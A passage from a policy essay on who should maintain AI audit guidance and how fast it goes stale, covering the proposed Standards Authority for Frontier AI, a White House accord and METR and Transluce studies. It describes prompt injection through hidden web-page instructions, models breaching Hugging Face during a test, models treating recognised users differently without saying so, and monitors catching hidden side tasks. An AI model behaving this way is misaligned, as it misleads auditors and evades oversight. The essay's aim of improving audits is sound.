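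Whoever decides on audit guidance also chooses what an audit has to cover, which can matter more than the quality of the tests. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

### Six tests for a steward

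A steward should be independent of the companies that auditors examine. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The same conditions would suit a steward if the payment rule were changed so that no payment depended on what the guidance requires.

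A steward also needs access to confidential findings, because developers and auditors often learn that a test has stopped working before anyone publishes it, and some results are too dangerous to publish. The steward's staff need the technical skill to build a test, run it on a current model and notice when a high score comes from cheating. They also have to work fast, and the best measure of speed is the time between new evidence appearing and auditors receiving revised guidance.

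Guidance is legitimate when people who lose an argument about it still have reason to accept the result. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to bodies that write climate standards for companies, suggests some practical checks. The standards body should count the companies it governs separately from independent experts and affected communities, so that nobody can disguise an industry majority. Industry should have no part in choosing the other groups' representatives. The body should also be able to show how it handled each comment, including why it rejected some.

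The last test is secure funding, from a source that can't stop the work overnight because of a missed renewal or an unwelcome decision.

These requirements often conflict. Developers control most of the confidential findings, so a steward that relies on their goodwill may lose access if it annoys them. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for a developer or recently did, so a strict rule against such ties would exclude much of the available expertise. Consultation makes a decision more legitimate but delays it. Outsiders also can't check a decision that rests on confidential evidence.

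The conflict between funding and independence is easier to fix. Suppose a steward spends $40 million a year and four developers each contribute $10 million voluntarily. A developer that dislikes a new test can threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget. A compulsory fee removes that threat. Listed companies in the United States pay such a fee towards the PCAOB, and they must keep paying even if they dislike an audit standard.

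### The candidates

The ratings below are judgements based on how these kinds of organisation have worked so far, and several are debatable. "Independence" means independence from AI developers.

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Skill | Speed | Legitimacy | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Strong | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Publicly funded non-profit | Strong | Mixed | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Weak |
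| Open community | Mixed | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Weak |
| Professional body | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Insurer | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | Weak | Mixed |
| Association of developers | Weak | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Weak | Mixed |

**A government institute** could maintain audit knowledge. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. According to EY, the Trump administration announced in May 2026 that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give CAISI access to models before release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, and maintains the Inspect software described earlier. Institutes like these don't depend on developers for income, and they can handle secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. Legislators could also give them the power to demand evidence,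 which a private steward would not have.

The main argument against them is political control. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government reviews frontier models before release, but the administration kept the framework private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In September a coalition asked President Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of model releases through what amounts to a licensing system that Congress has not explicitly authorized. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions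 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Auditors can't follow guidance they aren't allowed to read. If CAISI changed a test that Anthropic had just failed or passed, people would also wonder whether the White House had asked for the change. But CAISI's guidance doesn't have to be secret. NIST has published technical guidance openly for decades, and Congress could require CAISI to do the same.

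Congress has at least considered a larger role for CAISI. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on CAISI and a separate part on transparency and independent verification. In July, one of its two sponsors, Representative Jay Obernolte, released the text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which also covers independent evaluation. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

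One option is a publicly funded non-profit such as MITRE. It doesn't sell security products, and its work on ATT&CK and ATLAS shows that it can act quickly and handle sensitive reports. However, CVE's funding crisis showed the danger of relying on a single government funder. MITRE's catalogues also only describe attacks. A body that decides which models fail will face lobbying and lawsuits, and a good record with catalogues doesn't prove that MITRE could handle them.

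**An open community** such as OWASP could maintain audit knowledge. OWASP publishes its guides for free, and anyone can propose a correction. This suits knowledge that small companies need and can't afford to develop. But volunteers may leave a guide without a new edition for years, and an open project is a poor place to send a dangerous finding. A large developer might also come to dominate a project, without breaking any rule, if it assigned ten paid staff while everyone else worked in the evenings.

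**A professional body.** The AICPA's record of consultation and discipline gives it legitimacy, and members' fees give it a steady income that doesn't depend on one AI company. But its members earn money from audits, so it has some reason to favour work that accountants can do and bill for. It's also slow, and accountants rarely know how to test a language model. A new profession of AI auditors might fit the role better once it has enough members to support a professional body.

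**An insurer** pays when a test misses a danger, and its claims files describe failures that companies never made public. No other candidate has quite the same incentive to find out which tests predict losses. But under a policy with a $50 million limit, the insurer loses the same amount whether an agent does $50 million or $5 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to care about the largest disasters. An insurer that also sells certificates, as AIUC does, has the further conflicts described earlier.

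**An association of AI developers** could maintain audit knowledge. Developers have the newest models, the computing power to test them and many of the best specialists. They're also the first to see a test fail, sometimes months before anyone outside could. Critics worry that developers will make standards too easy, and also that they'll make them too expensive for competitors. Both could happen if an association were lenient about problems all its members share, such as agents that escape from test environments, but required costly procedures its members already follow. New competitors would then face high costs, and the public would still lack protection from the shared problems.

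### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three developers are already planning such a body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the organisation would need first-rate specialists and a lot of computing power. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

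Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

A detailed Chinese account of that report comes from Li Jia, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Under the plan, the authority would:

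- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- accredit audit firms and individual auditors
- set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation.

The companies had not decided whether the authority should also run tests. CAISI already does some of this testing, and some members of the working group thought it had too few resources for the job.

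The authority would therefore decide who is subject to an audit, who may carry it out and what the developer must report. The power to accredit auditors is particularly sensitive, because a firm that publishes an embarrassing report about Google could later have to apply for accreditation to a body that Google helped to set up and probably helps to fund.

The list of possible leaders illustrates the conflict between skill and independence. The names Li gives for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well. But Barnes's organisation evaluates developers' models, and Christiano has a formal role connected with one of the companies involved. (The companies hadn't approached everyone on the list, and some people may no longer be under consideration.)

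The plan also lacks much of what makes FINRA effective. The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a broker's business. A developer that left the new authority could keep selling its models. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority's enforcement powers have not been set out. Large customers might choose not to buy from developers outside the scheme.

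The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A draft executive order to create a public-private body stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, Li reports. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. So they probably did not choose self-regulation to avoid oversight, but the body they are planning would still lack it.

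Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with them, but his objection has some basis in the plan. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be among the first companies evaluated, but if their models became capable enough, they might later have to follow standards their competitors had written. *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社, adds that compliance costs could become another barrier for small companies.

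At the end of September, the authority was still a plan without settled leaders, members or enforcement powers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The document has one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies with frontier models should have:

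1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

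The accord creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start".

The third layer concerns auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls and ask it to spend three weeks checking a few of them. Another could let a specialist team with no other business at the company investigate for a year. Both could say they had kept the same commitment.

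Avani Desai runs Schellman, an AIUC-accredited auditor, and discloses that Schellman sells the kind of assurance the article recommends. Minimum qualifications and accreditation would probably bring Schellman business, and might exclude small teams that are good at testing models but have never applied for a certificate. The omissions are real despite Schellman's commercial interest. Desai also accepts that assurance firms need help from technical evaluators, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

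The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies under audit would decide the criteria as well. Three of the six signatories are also planning the Standards Authority. The meetings could bring Meta, xAI and Nvidia into that project, or produce a second set of standards that auditors would have to reconcile with the first.

The accord's name is also unclear. On 13 October, Londono (2026) wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, about a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies. This is very probably the same document, since both are voluntary, rely on self-regulation and have the same kind of parties. But Mascellino and Basu don't use the longer title, so the only evidence for the match is these similarities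 and the timing. A tally of the companies' commitments that lists both names would probably count the same one twice.

### The clearinghouse and the British plans

Under the accord, a developer can still choose its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the signing, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors instead. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee audit firms. Developers who opted in would pay it fees, which it would use to support auditing.

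Assigning auditors would remove the pressure to win repeat business that Zeltser criticised in AIUC-1. It would also help new firms, which find it hard to win a first client.

The fee is opt-in, so developers can presumably decline it, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to join. The proposal also concentrates on auditors, so someone else would have to maintain the tests they use unless the clearinghouse took on that job too.

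The government's own independence is a more difficult problem. The Federation argues that two Supreme Court cases have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies: *Loper Bright*, on how far courts should defer to an agency's reading of the law, and *Slaughter*, on the president's power to dismiss an agency's leaders. Yet the proposed clearinghouse would itself be federal. To address this, the Federation would have private auditors judge the models while the government oversees the auditors. This would make it harder for a president to dictate a finding, but a president who controlled the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors it accredited and where it sent them. Congress would need to act on the proposal.

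Britain has started by trying to develop the market for auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department says the figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market, so the total is a poor measure of how many people could audit a frontier developer.

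The roadmap dates from September 2025, and the government's website now labels it a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. In June 2026 the government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports. The consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption.

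Britain could divide the work between BCS, which could help define what an AI auditor should know, and the AI Security Institute, which already has people who can build tests. But the institute belongs to the department that wrote the roadmap and that also wants British companies to adopt more AI. If a demanding test delayed a popular product, the department's goals for auditing and adoption would conflict, so somebody outside the department should decide whether to use the test.

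### One objection, two designs

Suppose a developer objects to the test in the earlier hospital example, which uses instructions hidden in web pages. An agent passes if it obeys the instructions in no more than two of 100 attempts, and this developer's agent obeys them in eight. The developer argues that the testers switched off a filter that protects every customer, and offers confidential logs to show that with the filter on, the agent would have obeyed the instructions only once.

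Under **a single steward**, the objection goes to the organisation that wrote the test. Its staff know why they switched the filter off, and they may already have access to the developer's systems. They could examine the logs, repeat the test and announce a decision within three weeks.

They're judging their own work. If they change the test, outsiders can't tell whether they did so because of the logs or because of the developer's fees. If they refuse, the developer has nobody independent to appeal to. They may also withdraw the test as the easiest way to end the argument, and auditors would then stop checking for an attack that had just worked eight times.

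**Maintenance can be split between an open catalogue and a separate body that adopts criteria.** The catalogue describes each attack, how to test for it and what evidence there is that it works. The body decides which tests auditors must use, in which version and with what pass mark. The EU divides the work on harmonised standards in a similar way.

The catalogue's editors only have to decide whether hidden instructions can make an agent attack other computers. The developer's eight failures are further evidence that they can, so the editors keep the entry and add a note about the filter. The adopting body then considers whether the filter should be on during an audit, and could reasonably ask for results with and without it. The result with the filter is relevant to customers, while the other shows what could happen if somebody stole the model or got past the filter. Even if the developer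 wins the argument about the pass mark, auditors will still know about the attack.

This design takes longer. If the editors need two weeks and the adopting body needs six, the developer waits six weeks if they work at the same time and eight if they work one after the other. Meanwhile, auditors could report both results and mark the test as disputed, without withdrawing the developer's certificate. Some developers would then object to every test to gain time, so the original pass mark should apply again after eight weeks unless the body has upheld the objection. If the failure suggests an immediate danger to the public, the developer should keep the agent off the market while it waits.

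Two organisations can also end up using different versions of the test. The catalogue's editors might correct it in March while the adopting body still requires the January version, and each might expect the other to warn auditors. The two organisations would need a shared change log and a named person responsible for keeping the versions aligned. The open catalogue also can't accept the developer's confidential logs, but CAISI or the UK institute could examine them and publish a short statement of the findings without revealing how the filter works.

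When a test determines whether a dangerous model can be released, the benefits of separate bodies justify a few extra weeks. MITRE could maintain the catalogue, with OWASP's volunteers contributing practical tests. The adopting body is harder to find. The Standards Authority would be suitable only if developers held a minority of the votes and it had independent supervision. The clearinghouse is a better candidate, provided that Congress made its fee compulsory and, as far as the courts allow, protected its leaders from dismissal over a particular decision. Certificates for customer-service agents usually involve smaller risks, and a single steward could manage them adequately if an outside panel heard the appeals.

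## Can revision keep pace with model capabilities?

A steward with secure funding and a fair appeals process could still publish its guidance too late. The argument that revision can keep pace with the models has five premises:

1. Somebody notices relevant changes in models early.
2. A panel can judge the evidence about a change quickly.
3. A valid method exists for the panel to write down.
4. Regulators, certifiers and audit firms adopt the revision quickly.
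5. Auditors learn the new method before they need it.

Delays in noticing that guidance is out of date, judging what to change, adopting the revision and training people to use it each add weeks or months. If the guidance is missing a method because none exists yet, publishing revisions faster won't fill the gap.

### How much of the guidance would be out of date?

A simple model shows how much the delays matter. Suppose that each item in an audit manual becomes invalid at random, at a constant rate of λ per month, and that the publisher issues a revision every T months. The revision lag, L, is the number of months between the cut-off for new evidence and the use of the revised text in audits.

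When a revision comes into use, its evidence is already L months old. Just before the next one replaces it, the evidence is L + T months old. An item with evidence *a* months old is still valid with probability e^(−λ*a*), and averaging this over all ages from L to L + T gives the expected share of stale items:

stale share = 1 − e^(−λL) × (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

If half of all items become invalid within six months, λ is ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.116.

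| Schedule | T | L | Stale, if the median life is 6 months | Stale, if the median life is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every five years | 60 | 12 | 96% | Over 99% |
| Quarterly, as with AIUC-1 | 3 | 2 | 33% | 55% |
| Monthly | 1 | 1 | 16% | 29% |

The lifetimes in this illustration are guesses, and clinical recommendations usually last for years. But the formula shows where a publisher should spend its effort. With a six-month life and a quarterly schedule, cutting the lag from two months to one reduces the stale share to 25%. Keeping the two-month lag but publishing monthly also gives 25%. Even with daily revisions, a two-month lag would leave 21% of the items stale.

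The formula's assumptions are questionable. Items don't fail independently, since one new AI model may invalidate twenty of them on the same day. This wouldn't change the long-run average, but nearly all of the manual would work in some months and much of it would be useless in others. A publisher could do better than the formula by revising right after a major release instead of on a fixed date. Tests also tend to become less useful gradually as scores rise, so a new test is less likely to fail in its first month than the formula implies.

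The formula also counts all stale items equally, although an outdated rule on file formats does much less harm than a test that wrongly clears a dangerous model. And it assumes that every revision catches every stale item and replaces it with a valid one, which is too optimistic.

### Are models improving faster?

If models improve faster, λ may rise. The best-informed estimate of the pace at one company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

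Part of the evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also relied on private evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers have to take much on trust.

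People also disagree about what is causing the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI helping with the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suspects a one-off jump. OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's may have come a year later.

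A publisher of audit guidance could respond to a one-off jump by shortening its revision schedule once, but if AI keeps accelerating the research, any fixed schedule will eventually become too slow. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so planning on a one-off jump would be unwise.

Still, guidance won't necessarily go out of date twice as fast if models improve twice as fast. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the results, and warned that it may not extend to other areas. A hacking test might become outdated sooner while a test for harmful medical advice stays useful for as long as before.

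Much guidance also concerns the company rather than the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), compares how quickly different kinds of assurance lose their value. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing ways around its safeguards. Access controls and logging change more slowly, and a board's powers to stop a release rarely change. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they are plausible, and guidance on each subject probably goes out of date in the same order.

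Even the items about models can fail for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a leaked answer key or a new law. Suppose that half of λ comes from improving models and half from everything else. If models improve twice as fast, λ rises by half, and the median life falls from six months to four. On the quarterly schedule, 45% of the items would be stale, compared with 33% before and 55% if the median life had halved.

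The effect could also be larger than this. Better models score higher and find new ways to cheat, which can invalidate tests even while scores are still well below the maximum.

### Noticing a change

Developers usually have the evidence first and may not publish it. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

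On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned of that possibility 113 days late. If a publisher on the quarterly schedule learned of every change four months late, the stale share would rise from 33% to 58%.

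Even developers can be slow to recognize what their models have done. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs a company that sells verifiable AI, wants public evaluators to work alongside developers' engineers. Taylor compares this to chip factories, which measure a wafer after each step instead of finding out at the end that it has failed.

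METR's work at Anthropic suggests that seeing internal information before a model's release could help evaluators revise tests sooner. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most Anthropic employees had gained access to those models. An evaluator with this information could learn months before a public release that a test had stopped working.

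The evaluator would need permission to share this information. A developer might reasonably refuse to let a steward publish training metrics that could help its competitors, but it would have much less reason to block a one-line warning that a particular hacking test can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Access agreements should explicitly allow such warnings, because a dispute over redactions could easily take longer than the revision.

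### Judging the evidence

Early evidence is of limited use if people can't agree on what it means. METR's assessment took 11 weeks and about 15 interviews, and its staff still considered anything from 1.3 to three times plausible, even with unusually good access and a narrow question. METR (2026) didn't publish its review of Anthropic's February risk report until May. A panel that waited for outside reviews like these would miss at least one quarterly deadline.

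Capability measurements can also be imprecise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had nearly saturated the test. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that prediction much too conservative.

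But a panel doesn't always need a precise figure. If a criterion required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above four hours, the whole interval for Opus 4.6 would be above the threshold, and the panel could decide the same day. If the threshold were 40 hours, the test couldn't show whether the model exceeded it, and the panel would need longer tasks. Publishers can therefore speed up some decisions by choosing thresholds that current tests can measure well, provided those thresholds also make sense as limits on risk.

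Withdrawing a method also takes less evidence than adopting one, as with WHO's guidance on antibody drugs. A panel could agree to suspend a test within a week of one careful experiment, then take several months to choose its replacement.

### When there is no valid method

The premise that a valid method exists is the hardest to defend. For example, Transluce's August 2026 study found that models behave differently depending on who seems to be asking.

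Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues built profiles for 280 users in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They placed each user's email address and a short note about their work where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would see them. Claude then had to:

- choose what to do in an ethical dilemma, and say how confident it was that it would really do so
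- estimate its chance of solving difficult questions
- grade other answers
- respond to requests that might or might not be harmful.

None of the tasks related to the user. The researchers recorded the exact version of Claude Code and fixed the date shown to the model, so other teams can repeat the experiment.

With people well known in AI, Claude's confidence that it would follow through on its choices fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of ten. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat borderline requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious.

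Claude's written reasoning rarely revealed any of this. It mentioned recognising the user in 0.84% of 14,066 trials and being tested in 1.5%. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning, while the newest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. Searching the reasoning is still useful for some models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which mentioned the user in 63% of cases.

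An audit manual could sensibly tell auditors to repeat each test under several identities, but a list of identities that worked for one model could miss the problem in the next. When the researchers repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, Askell ranked only 45th out of 280, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect.

The comparison also needs a lot of data. If a model treats 20% of one user's requests as suspicious and 25% of another's, an auditor would need about 1,100 separate requests per user to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both users the same requests would reduce that number. A false email address may not hide the user's identity, because models can identify some authors from their writing style.

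Even a successful comparison would show only that the model treats two users differently. It wouldn't show how the model behaves when no auditor is present, and the auditor would still have to guess which user, if either, resembles the people who will use the model. Steinhardt, who co-wrote the study, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

The study undermines the assumption, built into most testing, that a model will treat an invented user at an invented company as it would treat a real one. The researchers didn't test whether models hide dangerous abilities from auditors, and they say the behaviour they found isn't obviously harmful.

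Faster revision cannot fix test items that have stopped working and have no valid replacement. If a tenth of the items in a manual were in this state, the stale share on the quarterly schedule would rise from 33% to 40%. Even if the publisher eliminated every delay, 10% would still be stale.

When no reliable test method exists, the manual can be up to date without one. An entry that reads "no reliable method known; do not treat a clean result as reassurance" is current, and it stops auditors from trusting a method that has failed. But the regulator still won't know whether the model is safe. A steward with money to spare might do more good by funding research on the missing methods than by moving from quarterly to monthly releases.

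### Should AI help revise the rules?

AI can help with the reading. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to look for signs of awareness in the reasoning from their 14,066 trials. A person spending two minutes on each trial would have needed about 470 hours. When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro, its AI agents flagged about four-fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers did, though not necessarily the same ones.

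AI tools can also search for new studies, screen them and extract the results, but the time they save is limited. In the Spanish study of clinical recommendations, a tool that screened and matched the references instantly and perfectly would still have left the researchers with about 600 hours of work. It also could not have found the relevant studies that their literature search missed.

A publisher also has to know whether the tool rejects relevant studies. Checking a random sample of the rejects can leave many of them undetected. If a tool rejects 38,000 references and a person reads 300 of them without finding a relevant one, about 1% of the rejects, or 380 references, could still be relevant. A better check is to include studies that the panel already knows are relevant and see whether the tool keeps them. For example, if the tool kept all 49 of the relevant references that the Spanish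 team's experts suggested, the panel could be fairly confident that the tool misses no more than about 6% of relevant studies of that kind.

Designing new tests is much harder for AI than sorting evidence. METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may change quickly, but for now AI is unlikely to supply the missing methods by itself.

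It is also unclear whether models should help to write audit manuals, because a model that does so helps to set the rules for itself or its successors. Even a model with no hidden goal might rate studies by its own developer too favorably, or miss the kinds of failure that it is prone to. In the Transluce study, Claude gave slightly lower grades when a well-known AI researcher appeared to be asking. A panel chair and an unknown assistant could therefore get different ratings from a model for the same study.

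Refusing all AI help would also be a mistake, because developers are using AI to build models faster, and a panel that reads everything by hand will lag further behind. One possible safeguard is to have a second model check the first. METR's February progress report (2026) describes an experiment in which one model monitored another for signs that it was pursuing a hidden side task. The monitor's success rate depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a weak but trusted monitor might not be enough.

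AI could reasonably search, sort and draft, with planted examples to measure what it misses. Two models from different developers should rate any study that could change a criterion, using prompts that don't identify who is asking, and people should review the disagreements. People should also make the final decisions on criteria and pass marks. They can also be biased, but they can declare their interests, explain their votes and be removed from the panel.

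### Adopting the revision

Even when a publisher revises guidance quickly, months can pass before anyone uses the new text. *Adapting World Health Organization COVID-19 living guidelines* (Zaror, Klenner and colleagues, 2025) describes how Argentina adapted WHO's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs. The panel adapted the recommendations in a meeting of only 3 hours and 40 minutes, an average of 27 minutes per recommendation, but the whole process took seven months from planning to publication.

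The Argentinian panel worked from the version WHO issued in July 2022. WHO replaced it that September, before the panel's first training session, and Argentina published its own text in June 2023. Using the older version probably did little harm, because the main changes in September concerned remdesivir and antibodies, which the panel wasn't considering. If the source text had changed every quarter, the Argentinian version would have been at least two editions behind when it came out.

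Argentina was far from the worst case. Zaror and colleagues cite a finding that two years into the pandemic, 93% of WHO's member states still recommended treatments that WHO did not recommend and that trials had shown to be ineffective. Some of those governments may have had other reasons for recommending them, but a free and frequently updated guideline evidently wasn't enough to prevent it.

AI auditing has some advantages over medicine in keeping guidance up to date. Hospitals in different countries can afford different treatments, so the Argentinian panel had good reason to consider local costs before it changed WHO's conditional recommendation for one antiviral to a conditional recommendation against it. A hacking test runs the same way in every country. The publisher can distribute it as software, and a certifier can require the latest version in its contracts, so one decision reaches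 every auditor at once.

That works for tests, but a new threshold may still have to wait for an agency to approve it or for a transition period to end. A publisher can't shorten either wait, but it can announce likely changes early so that an agency can start its own process before the final text appears.

### Training the auditors

Auditors have to understand a new method as well as receive it. Software can run a new test for them, but it can't determine whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that it stopped partway through the task.

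Frequent revision could give auditors a heavy workload. If a manual had 200 items with a median life of six months, about 59 would need replacing in each quarterly revision. An auditor who needed an hour to learn each new item would spend more than seven working days on this every quarter, before doing any audits. A team of six could divide the new items, which would take each auditor about ten hours.

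But dividing the work makes the team depend on each specialist, and AI auditing is already short of qualified people. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the roles it doesn't cover. If the only person who has learned the new method for testing agents is ill or leaves to work for a developer, the team has to delay the audit or use the old method.

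Publishers can reduce the load on auditors by not rewording methods that still work. If a revision replaces ten failed methods and also rewords forty others, auditors have to read all fifty to find out which changes matter. The items about evidence, independence and reporting change slowly, so auditors can learn them once and spend their training time on the tests.

Attending a course is weak evidence that an auditor has learned a new method. A publisher could instead release each method with the saved records of two or three practice audits, some with a planted fault, and ask auditors for their conclusions. An auditor who misses a fault could keep working on other parts of the audit and try again with a new set of records. The results would also help the publisher find unclear instructions, since these are the probable cause if half of the auditors miss the same fault.
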